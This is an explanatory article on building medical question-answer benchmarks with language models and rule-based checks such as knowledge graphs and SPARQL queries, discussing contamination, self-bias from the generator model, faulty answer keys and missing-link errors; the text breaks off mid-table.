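# Neurosymbolic Generation of Medical Question-Answer Benchmarks and Contamination by the Generator Model

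## Medical question sets and why language models now write them

A medical question-answer benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the same questions to many language models and rank the models by how often they give the recorded answer. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025), by Garcia, Sidulova and Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes this as a widely used way to evaluate language models for medical use.

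For a long time, people wrote the questions in medical benchmarks, but language models now write many of them. Because models make mistakes, benchmark builders often add parts that follow explicit rules, such as a database query, a store of medical facts, or a program that checks the format. The term "neurosymbolic" describes this pairing of a neural network with rule-based parts. Producing questions this way costs little, but the model can leave its own knowledge and mistakes in the test, which matters when researchers later use the test to score that model or a closely related one.

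### The parts of an item

An item is one question and everything that belongs to it. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) give a typical example from MedQA, their collection of medical licensing questions. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days, and he recently had unprotected sex while travelling. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for an enzyme that those cells release, but a culture grows nothing. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium.

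The correct answer, or key, is chlamydia. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers that should tempt a candidate who only partly knows the subject. According to the source passage in the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no obvious signs of inflammation there, but generally have white cells in the urine and a positive enzyme test.

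Any of these parts can be faulty while the others are sound. The key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, can be false. A distractor can be defensible. The passage may not support the key, or there may be no passage. Two doctors who searched the 18 textbooks that Jin and colleagues had gathered found enough evidence to answer 88% of a sample of the US questions.

### Four roles for a language model

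A language model can have four roles in a benchmark. The generator writes the questions, and often the answers and distractors too. The checker rejects generated items that look wrong. The evaluated model answers the questions, and the benchmark scores its answers. The judge decides whether free-text answers match the answer key. Multiple-choice items don't need a judge because a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the key.

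All four appear in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,756 cases from online medical forums. The cases are based on advice that verified physicians gave to real forum users. A small model, Qwen3-4B, acted as a generator by putting each discussion into a standard form and turning the physician's advice into a marking scheme. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the advice against retrieved medical literature. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers of the 38 evaluated models.

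The checker, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the evaluated models and scored 25.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. The judge comes from the same developer as GPT-5.2, which ranked first with 39.2%. These overlaps do not show that the scores are skewed, but readers cannot tell from the ranking alone whether they are.

### The older benchmarks and how they wore out

Two of the best-known sets come from exams. The US part of MedQA has 12,723 questions from licensing exams and mock tests, most of them descriptions of a patient like the one above. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) assembled MedMCQA from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. It is far larger, with 193,155 questions, but they are short and mostly test a single fact or judgement.

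Two others start from research articles. Many articles in the PubMed database have a question as their title. For *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) used these titles as questions, the abstracts without their conclusions as source passages, and "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the possible answers. Two annotators labelled 1,000 items, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and discussed their disagreements. The same team also made 211,300 items without human labelling, using a grammatical rule that turns a title such as "X predicts Y" into a question and sets the answer to "yes" or "no" depending on whether the title contains a negation. Of these answers, 92.8% were "yes". In BioASQ, a yearly competition since 2012, biomedical experts write new questions and attach the documents that answer them.

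These sets were hard when they appeared. The table compares the best model score at release with a human reference score and the best score in two autumn 2026 studies.

| Set | Best model at release | Human reference | Best score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US questions) | 36.7% (2020) | 87% | 96.9% |
| MedMCQA | 47% (2022) | 90% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | 68.1% (2019) | 78% | 81.6% |

The MedQA score is from Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, with 1,233 of 1,273 questions correct, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was second with 1,232. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are now too close to rank them.

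It is less clear whether MedMCQA and PubMedQA are saturated. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models and concluded that only MedQA is. It left out the strongest models of the time, so the remaining gap on MedMCQA may be smaller than it looks. The best score on PubMedQA has barely changed since GPT-4 reached 81.2% in 2023, perhaps partly because of faulty answer keys. Across four benchmarks, twelve models from six providers all missed the same 107 questions, 90 of them in MedMCQA and PubMedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. An audit with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician ruled on the keys, and Claude Opus 5.5 may misread the questions in the same way as the other models, but the pattern suggests that some of the missing points reflect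 faulty keys rather than model errors.

BioASQ is still hard for the best systems on some question types but not on others. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect top scores on yes/no questions in all four rounds when systems received the relevant documents. On questions whose answer was a list of names, the best F1 score, which combines completeness with precision and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.36 to 0.65.

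A saturated score is also weaker evidence of medical skill than it seems. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked for free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the three sets that can be tested this way.

The second complaint against the old sets is training-data contamination, which occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in an evaluated model's training text. MedQA and MedMCQA are exposed to this because all of the MedQA questions were freely available online before they became a benchmark, and much of MedMCQA came from open websites. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how PubMedQA can be contaminated even if a developer never downloads it. The passage and answer of each item come from the same PubMed article, so a developer who trains a model on PubMed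 may also be training it on the test.

Developers look for such overlaps by matching text. For Med-PaLM 2, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters, appeared in a training document. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a stricter check, which flags any training sample that shares eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test prompt and then compares the two more closely. Both methods require access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

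Outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw the questions in training, and the results are ambiguous. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest model succeeded about one time in four. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average, which suggests memory. But a language model, again serving as the rater, judged that 107 of a sample of 120 successful reconstructions could have been inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. When given the first half of a question and asked for the rest, models produced a near-verbatim completion in only 10 of 2,160 attempts, even with the dataset named.

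Yan and colleagues compared each model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff. They found that 84% of the 38 models did worse on the later cases, and interpreted this as a sign of pervasive contamination risk. But newer cases can also require newer medical knowledge, and giving the models retrieved documents recovered much of the loss, which is at least as consistent with outdated knowledge as with memorised questions. The evidence that leaked questions greatly inflate current medical scores is therefore weak. Fresh questions are still useful because nobody can rule out leakage for a closed model, and the best models already score near the maximum on MedQA.

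### The price of expert questions

Experts can write new questions, but they work slowly. BioASQ's experts produced 280 for the 2026 test, and its training set, which collects the questions from all earlier editions, holds 5,729. Garcia and colleagues list cost and variation in judgement between experts among the main limits on using human experts in evaluation.

For *RealMedQA*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used recommendations from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as ready-made answers and collected questions to match them. They hired six people, ranging from first-year medical students to first-year junior doctors, who wrote 1,150 question-answer pairs for about $2,930. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same instructions, generated 100,325 pairs for $14.

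Four of the students then rated 1,200 pairs, 800 written by people and 400 by the model, without knowing which were which. They judged whether a doctor would plausibly ask the question in practice and whether the recommendation answered it. Only 230 pairs (19%) received full marks on both criteria, with 22% of the human-written pairs doing so and 13% of the model's. The model's pairs still cost less, at about $9 for each fully acceptable pair compared with $17 for those written by people.

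Almost all of that $9 paid for reviewers' reading. Rating a pair cost $1.21 whoever had written it, and at a yield of 13% a reviewer has to read nearly eight pairs to find a good one. At that rate, reviewing everything GPT-3.5 wrote would have cost about $121,000. The reviewers also disagreed considerably. Their agreement on whether a recommendation answered the question, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.30 for human pairs and 0.24 for the model's. The 19% is therefore uncertain, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so its yield is a poor guide to what a current generator would achieve. The cost structure is more likely to last. Once a model does the writing, expert reviewing time becomes scarce, so builders have good reason to want checks that reject bad pairs before a person has to read them.

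### What the generator brings with it

The answers in RealMedQA came from published guidelines. A generator can also supply answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training without consulting a document. The name refers to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is broad and easy to use, but it comes without references, and the model's false statements are as fluent as its true ones.

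A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, for example "metformin – contraindicated in – severe kidney failure". A program can follow the link to obtain an answer key, collect other drugs as distractors, and check that none of them has the same link. The facts may be wrong or outdated, but someone can look up and correct each one. The generator model usually still words the question, so it selects which details of a case to mention and how to phrase them.

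The result is a second kind of contamination, generator contamination, in which the model's knowledge, errors or habits enter the questions or the answer key. In training-data contamination, by contrast, a model has seen test items during training. *MedPsy* (2026), on a family of small medical models, reports that questions from the MedQA training set appeared in the test set of another benchmark, MedXpertQA, so a model legitimately trained on MedQA had already seen part of the MedXpertQA test. Removing the overlapping items hardly changed the scores.

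One PubMedQA item asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. Human annotators set the key to "yes", but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered "no". If one of those models had written the item, the key would very probably have been "no", and all twelve would have gained a point whether or not that answer was correct. The ranking would not have changed, because every model gave the same answer. It changes when only the generator and related models share the answer in the key, because they gain the point and the others lose it. This is one source of self-bias, the extra margin a model has on a benchmark it wrote.

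A newly written question protects against the first kind of contamination because a model that finished training in spring cannot have been trained on a question written the following autumn. It does not protect against the second kind, because what the generator learned in training still shapes the questions it writes. LiveMedBench reduces the first kind but remains exposed to the second. It collects new cases every week, so leakage is unlikely for any model with an earlier cutoff. But Qwen3-4B selects which points of a physician's advice become marking criteria, and the pipeline discards the whole case if gpt-oss-120b finds that any of the advice conflicts with the retrieved evidence. This excludes cases in which the physician was right and gpt-oss-120b misread the evidence.

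## What a symbolic check can and cannot guarantee

A language model that checks another model's questions can misread the evidence, as gpt-oss-120b may have done when it discarded cases from LiveMedBench. A symbolic check applies explicit rules, queries or code instead of a model's judgement, so it gives the same result every time and anyone can inspect it. But passing the check shows only that an item satisfies those rules, which is usually much less than showing that the answer is correct.

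### What "neurosymbolic" means

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines neurosymbolic AI as a family of methods that combine neural and symbolic techniques to learn from data and reason logically. The neural techniques learn from incomplete and noisy material such as text, while the symbolic techniques reason over knowledge represented as predefined symbols and rules.

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, give a mathematical definition. For them, neurosymbolic inference means computing

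F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical sentence, and ω is one possible state of the world, in which every statement is either true or false. In the simplest case, the logic function l is 1 if φ holds in that state and 0 otherwise. The belief function b, which usually comes from a neural network, assigns a weight to that state. The measure m determines how to sum over the states, and when there are finitely many, the integral is an ordinary sum.

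Suppose a network processes some drug labels and outputs a probability of 0.95 that propranolol is contraindicated in asthma, meaning that people with asthma should not take it, and 0.90 that timolol is. Let φ be "exactly one of the two is contraindicated in asthma". If the two events are independent, the state with only propranolol contraindicated has a weight of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the state with only timolol contraindicated has a weight of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The other two states do not satisfy φ, so its probability is 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14. A question that offers both drugs as options and assumes a single right answer is therefore probably faulty.

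The benchmark pipelines described below do no such calculation. A language model writes text, and a separate program supplies, accepts or rejects part of it. Experts disagree on whether this counts as neurosymbolic. Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, call the definition an open challenge and include a language model linked to a knowledge graph among the disputed cases.

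*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies under a stricter rule that required the symbolic component to be explicit, structured and active while the system was running. This excluded systems that only search plain text. Yet in one of the four designs the review accepted, a program parses the model's output without verifying it. A reader can therefore infer very little from the label "neurosymbolic" about what a pipeline has checked.

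It is more informative to compare designs by how much authority they give the symbolic part. Gorenshtein and colleagues ranked their four designs this way and found that the median improvement over a baseline rose with authority, from 9% for parsing alone to 40% where the symbolic part could reject an output. This is weak evidence, because only 14 of the 21 studies reported a comparison, the ranges overlapped widely, and the reviewers rated all 21 at high risk of bias. The systems also differed from a benchmark pipeline, because they answered clinical questions or processed records rather than writing questions.

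### Four degrees of authority

A small invented example shows what changes as the symbolic part gains authority. Suppose a knowledge graph holds these six links, all of them true:

| Drug | Contraindicated in |
|---|---|
| Propranolol | Asthma |
| Propranolol | Very slow heart rate |
| Timolol | Very slow heart rate |
| Metformin | Severe kidney failure |
| Lisinopril | Previous angioedema (sudden deep swelling) |
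| Isotretinoin | Pregnancy |

The question is "Which of these drugs is contraindicated in asthma?" The key is propranolol, and the distractors are timolol, metformin and lisinopril.

| What the symbolic part does | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the format | The item is well formed | Any of the medical content |
| Checks the source | The source contains support for the key | The source, the distractors, the wording |
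| Supplies the fact | The key comes from a recorded fact | The record, the distractors, the wording |
| Computes the answer | The key follows from the records and, if tested, is the only option that does | Errors and gaps in the records, later rewording |

A format check confirms that the item has a question, four different options and a key that is one of them. The example passes, but it would also pass with metformin as the key. The answer depends entirely on the generator's parametric knowledge.

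Running the generator's output is a stronger test than checking its form. In *Generating Data for Symbolic Language with Large Language Models* (2023), Ye, Li and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write database queries, programs and other structured text. They sampled several candidates for each task, ran or parsed them, and kept the one whose result agreed best with the others. This improved quality more than a grammar check alone. But agreement among samples from one model shows only that the model is consistent. If a generator has learned that metformin is the answer, most of its samples will agree on metformin.

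A source check compares the key with a document or a graph. With a document, a program can confirm that it contains the sentence the generator quotes and that the sentence names both the drug and the condition. This catches invented quotations, but it can't determine what the sentence means. "Unlike propranolol, metformin is safe in asthma" contains "metformin" and "asthma", so it would pass as support for the wrong key. A language model could judge the meaning, but then the check would no longer be symbolic.

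With a graph, a program can look up the exact link, but some builders still leave the decision to a model. In Dynamic-KGQA, a general-knowledge question set, a language model judged whether the selected links supported the answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, examined 60 of its items by hand and found 45% correct, though the sample is small and the examiners were presenting a rival system. Several of the faulty items had a defensible key but also many other right answers, which a check on support for the key cannot detect. One asked for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and accepted only Lindsay Lohan.

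The program can also supply the fact, here the link between propranolol and asthma, and leave only the phrasing to the model. The answer key then comes from the graph instead of the model, so any error in the graph can make the key wrong. Zhang and colleagues inspected more than 1,000 items from 16 graph-based question sets and found that an average of 57% were correct. People had annotated or reworded many of these sets, so the figure reflects human mistakes as well as errors in the graphs. Some keys were out of date, including one that named Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, although he left office in 2016.

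*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) generated general-knowledge questions from a 2015 copy of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and rejected every question that relied on a link missing from the July 2025 version. This removes questions based on facts that editors have since deleted or replaced, but not those based on errors that nobody has noticed. Drug advice also changes, so a medical graph needs the same check against a current version.

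### Answers computed by a query

The symbolic part can guarantee the most when it works out the answer itself. With a query language such as SPARQL, a program can retrieve everything in a graph that fits a pattern. In the example, the pattern is "every x such that x – contraindicated in – asthma", and the result is propranolol. Executable guideline rules work out the answer from a patient's data instead of the graph's links.

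In Cattaneo and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4.1 receives a small sample of the graph and writes a question, an answer, a list of the links needed and a SPARQL query. A program runs the query on the whole graph and discards the item if the result does not include the model's answer or if the query does not use all the listed links. Only about 10–25% of candidates reach the final dataset.

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the query to return exactly the set of answers that the model gave. This reduced 15,451 items to 10,787, and 289 of 300 sampled from the remaining items (96.3%) were correct. When the two sets differ, a smaller model rewrites the query up to three times, and they keep the item if the new result matches the original answer. This repairs errors in the query, but it also lets the smaller model fit the query to the answer that the query should test.

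A multiple-choice item needs its own condition, because exactly one option must be right. If R is the set of drugs that the query returns and O is the set of options, the uniqueness check is

|R ∩ O| = 1

The asthma question passes because propranolol is the only option in R. A question about a very slow heart rate with the same four options would fail, because R would contain both propranolol and timolol. Replacing timolol with isotretinoin would fix it. The test that Cattaneo and colleagues use would accept the faulty version, because the model's answer is among the results. That works for their dataset, which records every answer the query returns, but not for a question meant to have only one correct answer.

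They also tried the method on Hetionet, a biomedical graph of 45,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other entities. One question was which compound reduces the expression of the gene EBP and has anxiety and raised blood creatinine as side effects. The generator's answer was sirolimus, but the query also returned pentamidine and temsirolimus. The query therefore revealed that a benchmark item with sirolimus as the key and temsirolimus as a distractor would have had two right answers.

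A query can't show whether a question is worth asking. Another Hetionet item asks for a biological process involving a gene regulated by a second gene with a particular molecular function. The answer follows from the graph, but a doctor is unlikely ever to need it.

### Why a missing link is not a "no"

The asthma item passes every test described so far, but it has two right answers. Timolol, like propranolol, is a beta blocker that can narrow the airways, so both are contraindicated in asthma. The graph lacks the link between timolol and asthma, so the uniqueness check counted only one right answer.

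The underlying problem is much older than language models. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways to interpret a fact missing from a database. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. In one of the paper's examples, there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a and b teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d, but under the open-world assumption the database cannot establish that any teacher belongs in the answer.

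The closed-world assumption is reasonable for an airline's own timetable, because the airline records all its flights. Reiter pointed out that the assumption presumes complete knowledge of the subject. Large knowledge graphs lack this. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a yes/no query about an absent statement should return "maybe" unless something else in the graph rules the statement out.

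A program that selects distractors by looking for drugs with no link to asthma in the graph treats every unknown relationship as false. This is the closed-world assumption, whether or not the program's builders intended it. It penalizes evaluated models for using correct medical knowledge that the graph lacks. For example, a model that chooses timolol gives a medically correct answer but is marked wrong.

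*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) shows how to measure such gaps. It compares the available graph with a hypothetical ideal graph that contains every true statement of the relevant kind. Recall is the share of those statements that the available graph contains, and the graph is complete for a query only when recall is 100%. Among the five drugs in the example, the ideal graph has two links for contraindications in asthma and the available graph has one, so recall is 50%.

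In practice, nobody has the ideal graph, so builders need a rule for deciding when to treat a missing fact as false. Under one common rule, the partial completeness assumption, they assume that if a graph lists at least one value for a property, it lists them all. This often works for properties with a single value, such as place of birth. It fails in the example because the graph lists one contraindication for timolol, the very slow heart rate, so builders would wrongly conclude that timolol has no others.

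Razniewski and colleagues describe safer options:

- A curator can declare part of the graph complete, for example all contraindications in asthma among a fixed list of drugs. Within that part, an absent link does mean "no".
- A builder can use relations that allow only one value. A human gene normally lies on one chromosome, so once the graph gives the right chromosome, the others are safe distractors.
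- A curator can store negative statements, such as "metformin – not contraindicated in – asthma". Nobody could record every negative fact in medicine, but a four-option question needs only three.

All three require someone with medical knowledge. A completeness declaration can be wrong, and "contraindicated" is not a perfectly sharp category, since some sources advise caution where others forbid a drug. A strong generator might well identify timolol as unsafe to use as a distractor, and screening the options with it could remove many such errors. But the model's parametric knowledge would then help to determine which answers are wrong, which the builders may have wanted to determine from the graph alone.

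### When the wording changes after the check

Even with a complete graph, an item can become flawed if a model rewords the question after the check. Suppose the builders have replaced timolol with isotretinoin, so that propranolol is the only right option. The generator then turns the question into a case: "A 61-year-old man with asthma and advanced kidney failure needs a new prescription. Which of these drugs is contraindicated?" The generator added the kidney failure as background detail, but it makes metformin a second right answer. The stored query still includes only asthma, so running it again would not detect the error.

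One example published by Cattaneo and colleagues shows such drift. The original question asked which Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer baseball film "was produced by Clarence Brown". A second language model, rephrasing the question to sound more natural, changed "produced by" to "directed by", although the query had checked only the producer.

To guard against bad rewording, the team gave GPT-4o-mini each reworded test-set question with the relevant links and kept the new wording only if the model answered correctly twice. Of 1,630 questions, 1,575 passed in their new wording, 47 reverted to the original wording, and 8 failed in both forms. This is a good test of whether a question is understandable, but a weak test of whether it has kept its meaning. For example, if the only link shown is between propranolol and asthma, a model will probably answer "propranolol" even if the question now asks which drug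 can be used with caution in asthma.

Independent human annotators compared 150 of the test questions with their queries, with two annotators per question. The question and query matched in 85.3% of the ratings, mostly matched in 10.7%, and did not match in 3.7%. No question received a non-matching rating from both annotators. The sample deliberately included many unusual question structures, so these percentages are not an estimate for the whole dataset.

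A more direct safeguard is to translate the final wording back into a query. A second model, which has not seen the original query, reads the question as evaluated models will see it and writes a query from it. A program then runs the new query and compares it with the original. For the reworded case, the new query retrieves drugs contraindicated in asthma or in severe kidney failure, which returns propranolol and metformin. Two options match, so the program rejects the item.

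The program should compare the queries as well as their results. If Clarence Brown both produced and directed the film, the two versions of that question return the same answer, so comparing only the results would miss the change.

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some evidence that this kind of translation can be accurate. In this logic benchmark, a program constructs the reasoning from abstract symbols, and a language model then gives the symbols a meaning and writes a story around them. To score the evaluated models, another model translates each step of their written proofs into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks whether the step follows. The verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 98.8% of steps, compared with 87.2% for the best language model judging without a prover, even though that model had reference solutions.

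Wu and colleagues applied this translation to the answers but not the questions. When they built the benchmark, Prover9 checked the formulas behind each story but not the story's text, so the final wording could drift from the formulas undetected. Their result also comes from short logical steps with a known vocabulary, and a clinical case is harder to translate.

Back-translation works best when the second model is unrelated to the generator, since two related models may misread a phrase in the same way. The graph's vocabulary also limits the check. If the reworded case describes a patient who had asthma only as a small child, but the graph has a single entry for asthma, the new query will be identical to the original and the item will pass.

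## Taking questions and answers from knowledge graphs and clinical guidelines

A program can compute an answer key only if the medical knowledge is in a form it can query. Benchmark builders either use an existing knowledge graph or turn textbooks and clinical guidelines into graphs or code. In the simplest designs, people build the graph and fixed templates supply the wording, so a language model writes nothing. In others, a model writes the patient case, the distractors or the whole item. Several recent pipelines also use a model to read the source. If the model misreads a guideline, its mistake becomes a rule, and every later check compares the items with that rule.

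### Questions from templates

Kahun, an Israeli company, makes a diagnostic tool that runs on a knowledge graph. Medical experts mapped the graph's more than 20 million relations from over 50,000 peer-reviewed publications. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) generated 105,222 multiple-choice questions from the graph without using a language model.

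Each link joins a source, usually a disorder, to a target, usually a symptom or sign, and may name a background population. The type of link determines the template, and a program fills in the names. A numeric question asks for the range that contains a recorded statistic. About 70% of all questions concern sensitivity, which here means the share of people with a disorder who have a certain finding. A numeric question about sensitivity might ask what share of adults with pneumonia have a cough and offer three ranges. A "semantic" question lists up to six targets and asks which are the most common in the disorder. Every question also offers "I do not know".

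Numeric questions largely avoid the problem of a second right answer. A program derives ranges from the spread of values in the graph, and a single recorded value falls in only one of them. The other ranges serve as distractors. The answer key can still be misleading, because when several entries produced the same question, the builders kept one copy and averaged the values. If one study found a low figure and another a high one, the key could be a middle range that neither study supports.

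GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of early 2024, each received 24,542 of the questions. They scored about the same on the semantic questions (68.4% and 68.7%). On the numeric questions, Claude scored 61.3% and GPT-4 56.7%, but Claude chose "I do not know" for 36% of them and GPT-4 for under 4%. Two physicians and four medical students also answered 100 numeric questions. When neither the people nor the models could decline to answer, the people averaged 78.2%, Claude 59.3% and GPT-4 53.3%. Both models are now too old for these scores to show what current models can do. Neither model wrote any part of the test, so self-bias cannot explain the gap between the two models.

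*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes 3,000 true-or-false questions from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies with over 78 million relations between 3.8 million concepts. Language models play a small part. GPT-4o-mini picks medical terms out of existing question sets, and a program retrieves the UMLS links for those terms. Language models also draft a sentence template for each of about 200 types of relation, and human experts check them.

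The program then fills in the names. It makes a true statement from an actual link, and a false one by replacing the link's object with another concept of the same type. One false statement, for instance, is that a certain multivitamin contains Lipitor. A model therefore influences the topics and wording, but the labels "true" and "false" come from the database.

The "false" labels depend on the closed-world assumption. Li and colleagues replaced a false statement if it appeared in their store of retrieved facts, which happened less than 1% of the time. That store holds only links around the chosen terms, so it could easily lack a true statement. Searching the whole UMLS would have been a stronger test. Some "true" labels are also debatable. One statement gives the gastrointestinal tract as the primary site of an adenoma of the bile duct outside the liver. GPT-4o-mini answered "false" and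 was marked wrong, although anatomists usually assign the bile ducts to the biliary tract.

Three quarters of the statements are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. The GPT models averaged 83% and the Llama 3 models 68%. Even the GPT models correctly identified only 69% of the true statements.

Wrong labels of this kind do not specifically favour a model that helped to make the test, because they did not come from a model. But templates produce stilted sentences about isolated facts, such as "The codeine hydrochloride is a contraindicated drug for the Deep Vein Thrombosis". Doctors mostly deal with patients who have several findings at once, and benchmark builders who want patient cases usually generate them with a language model.

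### Graph sampling with a model as the writer

PrimeKG is a public graph that combines 20 biomedical databases on genes, diseases, drugs and related subjects. For PrimeKGQA, a question set from the University of Hamburg, a program chose the facts and language models supplied the wording. Yan (2025), in *Generating a biomedical knowledge graph question answering dataset*, describes three steps:

1. A program cuts a small piece of two to four connected nodes out of the graph, for example a drug, a disease that it treats and a gene associated with that disease.
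2. A SPARQL query confirms that the graph supports the answer.
3. GPT-3, Mistral or LLaMA turns the piece and its answer into a question.

*PrimeKGQA, the dataset from paper* (2024) contains 83,999 question-answer pairs and the SPARQL query for each, so other researchers can check the answers against a newer version of the knowledge graph.

The remaining risk is that a question no longer matches its query. Domain experts rated samples for grammar and for whether each question fit its answer and its query. For the rest, the team relied on automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the words a generated question shares with a reference. Replacing "treats" with "causes" would barely change such a score. In January 2025 Yan wrote that problematic questions still needed correcting and that nobody had yet tested a model on the set. The set therefore provides no evidence on whether GPT-3, Mistral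 or LLaMA would have an advantage from having written the questions. A newer set, *BioGraphletQA*, extends the same idea to pieces of the graph with up to five nodes and has 119,856 question-answer pairs, most of them with passages from PubMed.

*Shattering the Shortcut* (Zi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ShatterMed-QA, a benchmark of 10,558 questions in English and Chinese designed to require two steps of reasoning. An automatic pipeline builds the benchmark's knowledge graph from medical texts, partly from summaries that a language model writes.

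In a medical graph, a few general entities such as "blood" and "inflammation" connect to almost everything. A path from diabetes to bone fracture through "blood" is short but doesn't explain how one leads to the other. Before forming any links, the pipeline discards every entity that occurs more than 50 times and any on a list of general words such as "patient". The path from diabetes to fracture then runs through the build-up of sugar-damaged molecules, which suppress the cells that form bone.

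Zi and colleagues call this removal of hubs "shattering", but it changed the graphs very little. The average shortest path between two entries grew from 3.55 to 3.60 steps in the Chinese graph and from 2.77 to 2.80 in the English one. Zi and colleagues did not compare questions made from the graphs before and after the removal, so there is no direct evidence that it made the questions harder.

Each question starts from a chain of three entries, A → bridge → B. A language model, which Zi and colleagues do not name, writes a patient case about A and asks about B without mentioning the bridge. To find a distractor, the program moves from the bridge to a neighbouring entry of the same kind and uses what that entry leads to. In their example, A is diabetes, the bridge is the build-up of sugar-damaged molecules, and B is an effect on bone-forming cells. The neighbouring entry is the build-up of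 sorbitol, and the distractor is the damage it does to the Schwann cells around nerves.

Both effects are complications of diabetes, so both options would be correct if the case described only a person with diabetes. The item has a single right answer only if the model writes enough detail into the case to point to the intended bridge.

Three physicians reviewed 700 questions, and Zi and colleagues report the results in detail for the 327 hard Chinese ones. The physicians judged 21 incorrect and 33 ambiguous, and found 9 that followed older textbooks instead of current guidelines. That left 264 sound questions, or 81%. A panel of language models had rated the same 327 questions 4.73 out of 5 on average for medical validity, so a high rating from the panel was poor evidence that a question was sound.

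The strongest evaluated models score close to the maximum. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, answered at least 96.9% of the questions correctly in each of the four subsets. It missed only 10 of the 327 hard Chinese questions, so it must have given the recorded answer to at least 11 of the 21 that the physicians considered incorrect. The recorded answers to some of these questions may have been right despite other faults, or the physicians may have been mistaken. But we would also expect this result if GPT-4.1 mini shared some of the generator's errors. Without the generator's name, readers can't tell whether the two models are related.

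Zi and colleagues instead emphasise that when GPT-5 mini failed a hard question, it chose the neighbouring distractor 53% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. They take this as a sign that models rely on shallow associations. However, the 53% is 35 of only 66 errors in 2,019 questions, and a partly correct distractor would attract errors in the same way.

### Graph-guided distractors

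A builder can also keep a human-written question and its correct answer and have a model replace only the wrong options. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this to six medical question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, to make them harder. DeepSeek V3 generated the new options using facts from the PrimeKG knowledge graph.

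DeepSeek V3 first lists the medical terms in the question and the answer. A program then matches each term to a node in PrimeKG by exact name or, if no name matches, by similarity of meaning. It measures similarity with an embedding φ, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If no node is similar enough, DeepSeek V3 picks one from the ten closest.

The program then walks through the graph from each node in the question. To steer the walk, it embeds the question Q and the correct answer A together:

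z = φ(Q‖A)

At each step, the search removes any neighbours of the current node that belong to the correct answer and ranks each remaining neighbour v by cos(φ(v), z), which is higher when the two meanings are closer. It follows the best k neighbours, so after n steps there are up to kⁿ paths from each starting node. DeepSeek V3 is then instructed to write distractors based on these paths, each of which must be misleading but strictly incorrect.

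Six models answered the questions with the original distractors, with distractors that DeepSeek V3 wrote without the graph, and with the graph-guided ones. The table gives mean accuracy over the six sets.

| Evaluated model | Original | DeepSeek V3 alone | DeepSeek V3 with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
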